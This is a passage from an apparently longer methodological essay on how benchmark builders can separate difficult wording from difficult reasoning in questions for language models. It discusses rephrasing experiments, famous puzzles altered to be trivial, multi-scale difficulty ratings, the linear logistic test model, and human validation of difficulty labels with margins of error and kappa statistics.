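WestEd's *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students*, a later American study, helps to separate these explanations. It compared original and simplified mathematics questions in three groups: English learners, other students who were not proficient in English language arts, and students who were proficient. According to Education Week (2010), about half of the students in each class, chosen at random, got the original questions and the rest got the simplified ones. Simplifying the language had the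 largest effect on English learners, a smaller effect on the other students who were not proficient, and almost none on the proficient students. If the mathematics had become easier, the proficient students should have gained too.

Jamal Abedi, who advised the study, called the effect "relatively small" even for English learners. WestEd reports that the results depended on how the researchers calculated the scores. Still, the pattern suggests that benchmark builders who test their wording on strong readers may find that it makes no difference, even if it makes the questions harder for weaker readers.

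### Rephrasing the questions a model got wrong

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, tested whether simpler grammar helps language models with school mathematics. They used five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and problems from GSM8K, SVAMP, MultiArith and ASDiv.

Each problem first received a score for grammatical load. On GSM8K, the problems a model got wrong scored on average 2.8 to 5.2 points higher than those it got right, depending on the model. The difference was statistically significant for all five models on GSM8K, four on SVAMP, three on ASDiv and one on MultiArith.

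But the score measures more than grammar. It has three parts:

score = (content words between linked words ÷ content words) + (most unfinished grammatical links at any point ÷ length) + content words,

where content words are nouns, names, verbs and numbers. The last part isn't divided by anything, so it dominates. "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday" has five content words, and the other two parts together add less than 1. Like the noun phrases in Srivatsa and Kochmar's study, content words also tend to be more numerous in problems that need more arithmetic.

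The rephrasing experiment was more direct. For each problem that a model got wrong, Williamson and colleagues found a grammatically similar problem that it had got right. They asked a Llama model to rewrite the missed problem in the form of the solved one, keeping the missed problem's meaning, then gave the new version to the model that had got it wrong. On GSM8K, reported accuracy rose from 24.0 to 35.7 percent for Granite, the weakest model, and from 84.5 to 88.9 percent for Qwen, the strongest. Gains on the other three sets ranged from 0.5 to 15.5 points.

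The weaker models often gained more points because they had more failures to correct. On GSM8K, rephrasing corrected 15 percent of Granite's failures, 28 percent of Qwen's and 32 percent of Llama's.

These gains are probably overstated, because the model was retested only on the problems it had failed. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 200 problems, however they are worded. It will fail about 100 of them. If a researcher rephrases only those 100 and tests the model on them again, it will solve about 50, and its accuracy will seem to rise from 50 to 75 percent. If the researcher rephrased all 200, the model would also fail about 50 of the problems it had solved before, and its accuracy would stay at about 50 percent.

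The models in the study always chose their most likely next word, so repeating a question unchanged should have given the same answer. But almost any change in wording can turn a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse. A fairer test would also rephrase the questions the models first got right, and would include rewrites that change the grammar without simplifying it. The study also did little to check that the rewrites kept the original meaning. One annotator looked at ten pairs, all of which the models had got right after rephrasing, so the sample was unlikely to include a rewrite that had spoiled the problem.

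### Explaining difficulty, then editing it

The rephrasing experiments start with grammar as a suspected cause of difficulty. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model suggest causes, then edited questions to test them. They used GSM8K, the commonsense questions in Winogrande, and logic tasks from the BBH benchmark, such as working out the order of seven objects.

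They proceeded in four steps:

1. They fitted a Rasch model to existing answers from 5,000 language models on GSM8K and Winogrande, and 3,811 on the logic tasks, to get a difficulty for each question.
2. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of hard and easy questions with these difficulties, and asked what made the hard ones harder. Some sets had 20 questions of each kind, and others had five pairs.
3. A second Gemini model decided which explanations applied to each question.
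4. A statistical procedure kept the explanations that were most useful for predicting difficulty, 40 of them for GSM8K.

The table lists four of the main explanations for GSM8K. For each one, it gives the difference in Rasch difficulty between the questions it applies to and the rest. A difference of 1.5 would lower a model's chance of success from 50 to 18 percent.

| Explanation | Share of questions | Difference in difficulty |
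|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results feed into later calculations | 51% | 1.50 |
| The solver must work out a rate, ratio or percentage | 9% | 2.04 |
| The solver must set up and solve an equation | 4% | 1.43 |
| The answer key contains an error | 1% | 3.70 |

Together, the 40 explanations accounted for 37 percent of the variation in difficulty among new GSM8K questions, about as much as a language model trained to predict difficulty from the text did. For Winogrande, they accounted for only 9 percent.

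Only one of the 40 explanations mentions complex sentence structure, and it applied to one of the 200 test questions. This is weak evidence that wording hardly matters in GSM8K, because the method could easily miss a gradual effect. The second Gemini model had to answer yes or no for each explanation and choose no when uncertain, so a question with slightly tangled grammar would count the same as one with clear grammar. Srivatsa and Kochmar measured wording on continuous scales and found that these measures helped predict failure on GSM8K.

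Questions that need an equation may also be harder for other reasons, so Cui and colleagues tested the explanations by editing questions. They drew 50 test questions from each of GSM8K and the logic tasks. A language model edited these to add or remove the feature that an explanation described, sometimes producing several versions of a question. Two language models then solved every edited question from scratch and checked that it was solvable and had changed as intended. The researchers compared the accuracy of small open models on the original and edited questions, using 17 models for GSM8K and 16 for the logic tasks.

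| Questions | Intended change | Edits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits with the intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Harder | 141 | 45.0% | 29.8% | 71% |
| GSM8K | Easier | 51 | 25.6% | 57.8% | 92% |
| Logic tasks | Harder | 67 | 60.6% | 36.8% | 78% |
| Logic tasks | Easier | 55 | 36.8% | 65.3% | 85% |

The effects extended beyond the weakest models. Llama 3 8B's accuracy, for example, rose from 43 to 94 percent on the GSM8K questions edited to be easier. A benchmark builder with too few questions at some difficulty level could use such edits to write more.

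The sizes of the effects are less certain than their directions. The "before" answers came from an older collection of results, while Cui and colleagues themselves ran the models on the edited questions. If their prompts or scoring were more generous, making questions easier would appear to have a larger effect than it really did, and making them harder a smaller one. But a general shift like this can't explain why accuracy fell after one type of edit and rose after the other.

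The edits also change the wording. In one example, the solver must find the total cost when Mishka buys three pairs each of shorts, pants and shoes at stated prices. The harder version adds three shirts at $15 each, which adds a multiplication and an addition to the solution but also six words and two numbers to the question. In another example, the easier version removes one of four dogs and the sentence about how far it walks.

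Six words probably don't explain much of a 15-point drop. Xu and colleagues had to add about 300 tokens to each problem to get a drop of that size, although they tested stronger models. The extra calculation, or the extra item to keep track of, is the more likely cause. To measure the effect of wording, the researchers could have added a sentence of the same length that required no calculation, such as one giving the colour of the shirts.

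The shirts also don't clearly add reasoning depth, because a solver can work out the cost of each kind of clothing independently. The experiment is good evidence that more work makes GSM8K questions harder for small models, but it doesn't separate the effect of reasoning depth from the effect of the amount of calculation.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

Wording can also matter because a model has seen it before. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles to remove the difficulty, and called the results "unpuzzles".

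One of the puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by either 0 or 3. For all of them to end up maroon, for example, the purple and yellow counts must both reach zero, so their difference at the start has to be a multiple of three. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of three.

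The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can simply meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

All ten models that Malek and colleagues tested on the full set did worse on the easy versions than on the original puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 79.4 to 17.5 percent. The score of o3, the best model on the easy versions, fell from 87.6 to 74.2 percent. Many wrong answers repeated the solution to the original puzzle.

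For 64 of the unpuzzles, the researchers also made versions with the same logic in a new setting. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a rival. The table gives the accuracy of four models on these 64 items.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
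| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models tested on these items scored 5 to 19 points higher in the new setting. Since the logic was the same, the unpuzzles' resemblance to the famous versions must have caused many of the failures. Readability formulas would not detect this effect, because changing 13 to 15 doesn't make a sentence harder to read.

The table covers three of the four cells in the two-by-two design: familiar wording with hard reasoning, familiar wording with easy reasoning, and new wording with easy reasoning. It has no hard puzzles in a new setting, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4o's 58 percent on the famous puzzles came from reasoning and how much from remembering the answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones generally did better on unpuzzles, so current models may make this mistake less often.

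### Checking a rewrite

A rewrite meant to change only the wording must have the same answer as the original. The best check is to have at least two people or models solve it without seeing the answer key. If 5 percent of the rewrites are faulty and a model fails all of those, its accuracy can fall by up to 5 percentage points for that reason alone.

The rewritten question must also require the same steps as the original, so someone should write out the solutions to both versions and compare them. Replacing "a dozen eggs" with "12 eggs" simplifies the wording but also removes the need to know that a dozen is 12. Replacing "three boxes of four pens" with "12 pens in three boxes" does one of the calculations for the solver. In an experiment on reasoning, the number of steps should change as planned, while grammar, vocabulary and length stay as close as possible to the original.

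Ambiguity introduced by rewording is easier to miss, because a checker who knows the original question will read the new version as meaning the same thing. "Tom has four more pens than Ben and Ana" could mean four more than each of them has, or four more than they have together. People who haven't seen the original should therefore check the rewrite and say whether they can find a second reasonable answer.

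Each question needs several plain and several complex versions, because any single phrasing may suit a model or confuse it. Suppose a model scores 76, 71 and 69 percent on three plain versions of a set of questions, and 70, 66 and 62 percent on three complex versions. Its average score is 6 points lower on the complex versions. A researcher who had written only one version of each kind could have found anything from a 14-point drop to a 1-point gain.

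## Rating language and reasoning demands on separate scales

Writing several versions of every question is a lot of work for a benchmark with thousands of them. A builder can instead rate how much reading, reasoning, knowledge and so on each existing question demands. Unlike a single label, the resulting profile distinguishes a question with difficult wording from one with difficult reasoning.

### Eighteen scales

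*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, or how long a competent person would need, and atypicality, or how unlikely a solver is to have seen the question before.

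Every scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) and has a rubric that describes each level and gives three examples of it. The full rubrics are in Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. In the rubric for logical reasoning, working out what day comes after Monday is level 1. At level 4, a solver has to choose an order for recording seven albums so that F comes second, H comes somewhere before L, and three other conditions hold. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study.

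Zhou and colleagues want a level to mean the same on every scale. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(level − 1) can solve a question, so one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. More exactly, the level is the smallest number L for which at least 95 percent of random groups of 10^L people would include someone with the right answer. (They write "highest", but a larger group can only have a better chance.)

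The levels haven't been calibrated against real people, and some of the examples don't fit the rule. In the album question, three of the four possible orders visibly break a condition, which means far more than one person in a thousand could answer it. Comparing levels within a scale is safer than concluding that level 4 logic is as demanding as level 4 chemistry.

Now take the plain and tangled versions of the question about Ana, Ben and Cara. Going by the rubrics, a rater might give them these levels:

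| Scale | Plain version | Tangled version |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences and professions | 0 | 3 or 4 |
| Volume | 1 | 1 |
| Atypicality | 2 | 4 |

Both versions require a solver to combine two clear statements, which is level 2 reasoning, and both take less than a minute. The rater would account for the tangled wording on the comprehension scale, but also on the applied knowledge and atypicality scales. The applied knowledge rubric puts common legal terms such as "plaintiff" at level 3, and "puisne" is much rarer. One level 4 example in the atypicality rubric is a simple question about the brain in needlessly technical language.

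The profile separates wording from reasoning here, since the reasoning level stays the same. But adding up the levels would count the wording three times. The comprehension scale also includes some reasoning. One of its level 3 examples requires noticing that two statements in an employee handbook may contradict each other. Its levels depend mostly on layers of meaning and connections between ideas, and very little on grammar, so two raters could easily disagree about a sentence with a literal meaning but convoluted grammar. A benchmark builder who wants to measure linguistic complexity alone would do better to count nested clauses and rare words.

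Zhou and colleagues allow some overlap between scales. They treat two scales as distinct if many tasks could require a high level of one but not of the other. For example, a problem about cutting up a 2,019-sided polygon is rated level 5+ for logical reasoning but only level 1 for spatial reasoning. Across the 16,108 questions, most pairs of scales had low or moderate correlations. The two correlations above 0.8 both involved the scale for learning and abstraction, which suggests that raters would lose little by merging it with another.

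### A language model as the rater

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made the ratings. For each one, it was given one rubric and one question and told to reason step by step, then finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale, so making all 289,944 ratings by hand would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

Zhou and colleagues give GPT-4o's full ratings for a few questions. GPT-4o rated one, about a 58-year-old man, 3 for verbal comprehension, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning, 4 for natural science and 5 for applied science. If a model failed this question, the cause would more likely be missing professional knowledge than weak reasoning, a distinction that a "hard" label would not show.

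To check GPT-4o, five people rated samples of 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question. Where their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise they took a majority vote. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance of ratings picked at random from all six levels).

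Random ratings would have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.9. If three people rate a question 2, 3 and 3, the variance of their ratings is 0.33, so r_WG is 1 − 0.33/2.9, or 0.89. The human raters' average r_WG was 0.83 before any discussion. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86. It was 0.87 for verbal comprehension, 0.89 for logical reasoning and 0.75 for applied knowledge, the lowest.

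These figures are less impressive than they sound. If two raters each tossed a coin for every question and wrote down 1 for heads and 2 for tails, their r_WG would average about 0.91, but their kappa would be around 0. The real raters can't all have stayed within so narrow a range, because the samples included at least three questions from each level, but r_WG alone doesn't show how well they could tell neighbouring levels apart. The five raters also helped write the study, and outsiders using the same rubrics would probably agree less.

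GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, so its ratings might partly reflect which questions are hard for GPT-4o in particular. Its successes and failures were the easiest to predict from the ratings. But they were also the easiest to predict for two other programs, which used only the text of the questions. One reason may be that the researchers discarded the roughly 12 percent of questions for which two grading models didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly.

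When DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different company, did the rating instead, it agreed with people almost as well (0.83) and its ratings predicted results about equally well. The findings therefore don't depend on GPT-4o. The two models could still make the same mistakes, since they were trained on much of the same public text. For example, a model that recognises the famous chameleon puzzle might give the trivial version a high reasoning level, for the same reason that the tested models got it wrong. People who work out the answer before rating the question are a better check on such cases than a second model.

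A model can also answer a question correctly without being able to describe what the question required. Hwang, Kim and Lee tested this in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025), using two narrower scales. One measures how much of the passage a reader needs as evidence, and the other measures how much the reader has to transform the passage's wording to reach the answer. If a passage states that "the shop shut at noon", a question about when the shop shut requires only matching words, while one about whether a customer could have bought bread at three requires an inference. The models' ratings came reasonably close to people's, but models sometimes answered a question correctly and misidentified the reasoning they had used. High accuracy on a benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a model can rate its questions well.

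### What existing benchmarks demand

Zhou and colleagues used each question's profile to check whether benchmarks measure what their builders intended. A benchmark is *sensitive* to an ability if its questions have an average level of at least 2 on that ability's scale and a standard deviation of at least 1. It is *specific* if the average is below 2 on the scale for every ability it isn't meant to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria. The table shows five of them.

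| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Scales it is sensitive to, with average level |
|---|---|---|
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning (3.4), learning and abstraction (3.1), identifying relevant information (2.6), attention (2.3) |
| LSAT | Analytical and logical reasoning, reading comprehension | Everyday knowledge (2.9), social science and humanities (2.1) |
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Applied science (2.1), social science and humanities (2.0) |
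| MedCalcBench | Medical knowledge and calculation | Attention (2.0) |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge (2.4) |

The row for the LSAT, an American law school admission test, means that differences in difficulty between its questions probably don't come from differences in reasoning level. A builder who divided the questions into easy, medium and hard tiers by pass rate might mostly be sorting them by something else, such as the knowledge they require. The questions may still need logic. The album question, which is much like an LSAT puzzle, is the rubric's example of level 4 reasoning. If nearly all the LSAT questions are at levels 3 and 4, the standard deviation will be below 1 and the test will fail the criterion however much reasoning it takes.

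Profiles can also explain scores that seem inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, got 61.8 percent on the easier half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 59.1 percent on GPQA. The two scores are close even though the GPQA questions have lower reasoning levels, because those questions require more knowledge of natural and applied science. On the harder half of OlymMATH, which mainly adds reasoning, the model got only 13.3 percent.

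Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would get a question right. Given one question the model had solved and one it had failed, the program gave the solved one the higher chance of success in 84 percent of cases, on average across the 15 models. For benchmarks the program hadn't seen in training, this fell to 75 percent. These results look much stronger than the weak correlations that Brant and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues found when models judged exam questions, but the 20 benchmarks contain many pairs like a grade-school date calculation and an olympiad problem, which are much easier to rank than two questions from the same medical exam.

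Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting with only atypicality, volume and how hard the answer is to guess. These predictions were right 74 percent of the time, so a good part of what makes these questions hard for models could be their length, format and unfamiliarity. Predictions from the other ratings were right 83 percent of the time, almost as often as predictions from all the ratings together. The two groups of ratings evidently carry much of the same information, which makes it hard to tell which demands cause the failures.

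### Adding up the demands

A profile lists what a question demands, but doesn't show how much each demand contributes to its difficulty. Educational testers have had a method for estimating this since 1973, when the psychologist Gerhard Fischer described the *linear logistic test model*. It keeps the Rasch formula but replaces each question's separate difficulty number with a weighted sum of its features. With three features, this might be:

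difficulty = −2 + 0.5 × steps + 0.5 × clause depth + 0.25 × rare words,

where clause depth is the number of clauses nested inside one another. The weights here are invented. In practice, a computer adjusts them until the predicted answers match a panel's real answers as closely as possible. The last column of the table gives the chance of a right answer for a respondent with ability 0.

| Question | Steps | Clause depth | Rare words | Difficulty | Chance |
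|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 73% |
| Short and tangled | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Long and plain | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 38% |

A builder who looked only at pass rates would label the last two questions the same. The weights show that wording added 1.5 to the difficulty of one and three extra steps added 1.5 to the other.

The model also estimates far fewer numbers. For 200 questions, an ordinary Rasch model estimates 200 difficulties, while this one estimates three weights and a constant. Because it computes difficulty from features, it can also predict how hard a new question will be before anyone answers it. The drawback is that it assigns the same difficulty to all questions with the same features, which is rarely accurate. Even the explanations that Cui and colleagues collected for GSM8K didn't account for most of the variation in difficulty.

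### When every long problem is also wordy

The weights are only as good as the mix of questions behind them. Suppose a benchmark contains three kinds of question, and clause depth always happens to be half the number of steps:

| Steps | Clause depth | Measured difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 |

One explanation is that each step adds 0.5 and nesting adds nothing, since −2 + 0.5 × 6 = 1. Another is that each level of nesting adds 1 and steps add nothing, since −2 + 1 × 3 = 1. A third is that each step adds 0.25 and each level of nesting adds 0.5. All three fit every row perfectly, and so do infinitely many others. Statisticians call this problem *collinearity*, and collecting more answers to the same kinds of question wouldn't solve it.

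The choice of explanation matters when the builder writes a six-step question without nested clauses. Its difficulty is 1 under the first explanation, −2 under the second and −0.5 under the third, so a respondent with ability 0 would have a 27, 88 or 62 percent chance of getting it right.

Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but strong correlations still make their weights much less precise. If steps and clause depth have a correlation of 0.9, a builder needs roughly five times as many questions to estimate their weights as precisely as if they were unrelated, and almost three times as many at 0.8. It is more efficient to write the missing kinds of question, which are plainly worded ones with many steps and tangled ones with few, as in the two-by-two design. A few dozen of these can improve the estimates more than thousands of typical questions.

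### Demands that don't simply add up

Fischer's model assumes that a nested clause adds the same amount to a question's difficulty whether the question takes two steps or ten. The clause could add more to a longer question, because a solver busy with a long calculation may have less attention left for the grammar. It could also add less if one ability makes up for another, as when someone who can't see a face well recognises the person by voice.

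Zhou and colleagues' main prediction program can learn that one demand matters more when another is high. They compared it with a simpler program that only adds up weighted demands. In predicting GPT-4o's results, the main program picked the solved question 88 percent of the time and the simpler one 85 percent, so adding up demands works almost as well. The difference may not come from interactions between demands, because the main program can also learn that a single demand has little effect up to level 3 and a large effect above it.

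A builder who suspects that two features interact can add the interaction, such as steps multiplied by clause depth, as another feature with its own weight. This is manageable with three features, but 18 scales form 153 possible pairs, and many combinations of levels rarely occur in existing benchmarks.

Fischer's model also gives every respondent the same weights and a single ability. That doesn't suit language models well, since Amouyal and colleagues found that nested sentences confused the smaller Llama models but not the largest. Zhou and colleagues instead give each model a separate ability on every scale, defined as the level at which it gets half the questions right. To find a model's result at level 3 of logical reasoning, they use only level 3 questions on which no other demand is above 3, since a model might otherwise fail because of, say, level 5 chemistry. But a question with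 level 3 reasoning can still have level 3 comprehension, and a model that fails because it misreads the question will appear worse at reasoning than it is.

### Taking a skill away

Ratings show what a question seems to require. Researchers can also test whether it requires a skill by removing the information that skill depends on and checking whether a model can still answer. *JustLogic* did this for reasoning by deleting the premises. Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues had already developed the approach for reading tests. Their 2019 paper, *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, matched each of 12 skills with a way of altering the text.

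To test for grammar, for instance, they shuffled the words within each sentence. "Sarah saw dark clouds and took an umbrella" might become "umbrella clouds took an Sarah and dark saw". A solver asked what Sarah took can still guess the umbrella, so the question is a poor test of grammar. Asking who is older in "Ben is older than Cara" is a better test, because nobody can tell once the words are shuffled.

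Across ten datasets, a strong model of the time kept on average 78.5 percent of its original score when the words were shuffled, and 89.2 percent when given only content words, without words like "the" and "of". A model that scored 80 percent on the intact text would get about 63 percent on the shuffled text and 71 percent on the content words alone. Most of the questions it could answer apparently didn't require understanding the grammar, even if the sentences looked complicated. A rater who gave those questions a high comprehension level would have been rating the difficulty of the passage rather than what the questions required.

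The test gives stronger evidence when the model still succeeds than when it fails. A correct answer from shuffled words shows that the model didn't need the original word order for that question, though it may have guessed. If it fails, the question may require grammar, or the model may just handle unfamiliar text badly. The results also apply only to the model tested. Current models may be much better at reconstructing a shuffled sentence, so they could pass by using the knowledge of grammar that the test is designed to make useless.

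## Human studies that check difficulty labels

A benchmark builder needs human participants to find out whether people find a question hard. Participants can answer the questions without seeing the labels, rate each question on a written rubric, or say which of two questions is harder. Shuffling a question's words can show that a particular model doesn't need the grammar, but it doesn't measure difficulty for people.

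If a hundred people answer each version of the question about Cara, plain and tangled, the tangled one will probably have the higher error rate, but the answers won't show why. People who rate both versions on a rubric can record that the reasoning is the same and the wording is worse. However, their ratings are opinions, and the teachers in Impara and Plake's study were often wrong about how many students would succeed. People who compare the two versions will probably call the tangled one harder, but their choice won't show why, or whether either version is hard at all.

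### Blind answering in PARSE

PARSE, the Persian benchmark by Mozafari and colleagues, has 10,800 questions, all written by GPT-4o. The researchers requested 30 questions at a time, ten each at easy, medium and hard, so each label records the difficulty they requested. A third of the questions are yes-or-no, a third multiple-choice and a third short-answer. Each type has six kinds of question, such as questions that contain a negation or have several right answers, and each kind has 200 questions at each difficulty level.

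Mozafari and colleagues wanted hard questions to require deep reasoning, combine several ideas or depend on subtle differences in meaning. They rejected questions whose difficulty came from convoluted grammar or obscure words, but don't report how many they rejected or how they measured either problem.

To test the difficulty labels, three annotators answered 270 questions without seeing the labels. They knew whether each question was yes-or-no, multiple-choice or short-answer, but not which of the six kinds it was. Hiding the kind was sensible because in one kind of multiple-choice question the right answer is always "None". For all three question types, the annotators did best on the easy questions, worse on the medium and worst on the hard.

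The mix of questions can't explain this result, because the sample had five questions of every kind at every level. The equal mix matters because some kinds of question in PARSE are much harder than others. Llama 3 70B, given instructions in Persian and no examples, got 95 percent of the simple multi-hop yes-or-no questions right but only 57 percent of those that involved a comparison. In Pall's IndiaFinBench, by contrast, the mix of tasks may have raised scores on the hard questions.

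### What 30 questions can show

The 270 questions include 30 for each combination of question type and level, so chance has a large effect on the scores. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions).

If people get 70 percent of a sample of 30 medium multiple-choice questions right, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 30), or about 16 percentage points. Their accuracy on all such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 86 percent. The difference in accuracy between two difficulty levels is even less certain, because both scores contain error. The table assumes an accuracy of about 70 percent at each level.

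| Questions per level | Margin for one level | Margin for the gap between two levels |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±16 points | ±23 points |
| 90 | ±9 points | ±13 points |
| 160 | ±7 points | ±10 points |
| 650 | ±4 points | ±5 points |

Combining PARSE's three question types gives 90 questions per level. Having three people answer each question also helps, but less than tripling the number of questions would. If all three miss the same unusually tricky question, that doesn't show that other questions with its label are tricky too.

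The order of PARSE's levels is more certain than the size of the gaps between them. If the labels were unrelated to difficulty, all six possible orders would be equally likely, so the right order would appear in one question type one time in six, and in all three types one time in 216. The labels therefore almost certainly contain some information about what these annotators found hard.

Guessing makes it harder to compare the gap between easy and hard scores across question types. Suppose people know the answers to 80 percent of the easy questions and 40 percent of the hard ones, and guess the rest. On short-answer questions, where guesses rarely succeed, they score about 80 and 40 percent. On multiple-choice questions with four options and one right answer, they score 85 and 55 percent, and on yes-or-no questions, 90 and 70 percent. The gap falls from about 40 points to 30 and then 20,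 although the labels are equally accurate for all three types.

### Are PARSE's hard questions also harder to read?

The blind answers can't show whether Mozafari and colleagues kept difficult wording out of the hard tier, since difficult wording would also have led to more mistakes there.

Another part of the study came close to testing this. Twelve native Persian speakers rated 1,080 questions, a tenth of the benchmark, for ambiguity, readability and correctness on scales from 1 to 5, where higher scores were better. They worked in four groups of three, each rating a different 270 questions. Readability averaged 4.67, but Mozafari and colleagues report it only by annotator group, not by difficulty label.

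The published figures don't show that the hard questions are as easy to read as the easy ones. The average would be 4.67 if the easy, medium and hard questions were equally readable, but also if they scored 4.95, 4.75 and 4.30, which would make the hard questions noticeably harder to read.

The existing ratings are enough to compare the difficulty levels. Each group rated five questions of every kind at every level, so the data cover 360 easy, 360 medium and 360 hard questions. The groups' average readability scores ranged from 4.41 to 4.90 even though they rated the same mix of questions, presumably because some groups were stricter than others. Each annotator rated equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, so comparing the levels within each annotator's ratings would remove this effect.

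The result would still depend on what the annotators understood by "readability". Mozafari and colleagues take the high scores to mean that the Persian is grammatical and fluent, but a grammatical sentence can still be hard to follow, like the nested one about the man, the teacher and the student. Asking annotators whether they had to read a question twice would test more directly whether it is hard to follow.

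The annotators may also have been unusually good readers, since all twelve had studied at university. Like the proficient students in WestEd's study, they might have had no trouble with wording that would confuse a weaker reader.

### Rating the depth of reasoning

A rubric can directly measure how much reasoning a question needs. In *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) selected 862 questions from eight medical question collections, choosing ones that fewer than half of the language models they tested got right. Models can get a question wrong because it requires an obscure fact, so the researchers also checked whether the selected questions needed more reasoning.

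Four medical students rated 180 questions, half from the selected set and half from the original collections. They first discussed ten practice questions, then worked independently. They used a five-level rubric based on the minimum number of inferences needed to reach the answer, from direct recall to complex reasoning with five or more steps. Most of the original questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two general academic benchmarks, were at levels 1 and 2. The selected questions were much more often at levels 4 and 5.

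Blind answering couldn't have shown this, because it only shows whether people succeed, and the students judged the reasoning as well. The study doesn't show how much the wording contributed, since the rubric has no scale for it. The rubric's examples for levels 1 and 2 are one-line questions, such as how many lobes a tooth needs to form, while those for levels 3 to 5 are long descriptions of patients. A student who just gave longer questions higher levels would therefore often have agreed with the others.

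Raters can also agree on the number of steps when the steps themselves are wrong. One example in the rubric describes a man who delivers packages and has a high fever, a dry cough and a wide shadow near his heart on a chest X-ray. The question asks for a characteristic of the organism responsible, and the right answer is a capsule made of D-glutamate. All four students counted three steps. But the explanation printed with the example wrongly attributes the capsule to *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia. The capsule belongs to the anthrax bacterium, which fits the packages and the X-ray. Because the explanation relies on a wrong diagnosis, counting its steps doesn't show how many a correct solution takes.

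Raters also need to know whose difficulty they are judging. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) instructs annotators to rate difficulty from 1 to 5 for a competent person with Islamic knowledge, not for themselves. They then record separately whether the question needs more than recall and whether it needs several steps. A question about an obscure name could therefore be rated 5 and still be marked as needing no reasoning. A separate rating for wording would be easy to add.

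### Agreement beyond chance

Shao and colleagues measured agreement between the students with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. For each question, they calculated the share of pairs of raters who chose the same level, then averaged these shares to get the observed agreement. Chance agreement is what they would expect if the raters had assigned levels at random, using each level as often as they really did. Then

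kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two pairs of raters each label 100 questions, and every rater calls 30 questions easy, 40 medium and 30 hard.

| Labels given to a question | Raters A and B | Raters C and D | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both easy | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Both medium | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Both hard | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| One easy, one medium | 20 | 0 | 1 |
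| One medium, one hard | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| One easy, one hard | 0 | 40 | 4 |

Each pair agrees on 60 questions. By chance, two such raters would both say "easy" 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), "medium" 16 percent and "hard" 9 percent, so they would agree 34 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or 0.39, for both pairs.

That is misleading, because A and B never differ by more than one level, while C and D give opposite labels to 40 questions. Ordinary kappa ignores the order of the labels, so it treats easy versus hard as no worse than easy versus medium. Weighted kappa uses the penalties in the last column, which are the squares of the distances between labels:

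weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance).

The average penalty is 0.4 for A and B and 1.6 for C and D, compared with 1.2 expected by chance. Weighted kappa is therefore 0.67 for A and B and −0.33 for C and D, who agree less than they would if they labelled at random.

Shao and colleagues report an unweighted kappa of 0.62 across all 180 questions, which they call substantial agreement. Unweighted kappa ignores the size of a disagreement. For the question about teeth, the students counted 2, 1, 2 and 1 steps, so two of the six pairs of students agreed. Counts of 5, 1, 5 and 1 would have given the same observed agreement. A weighted kappa would show whether most of the disagreements were small. If they were, 0.62 makes the ratings look less consistent than they are.

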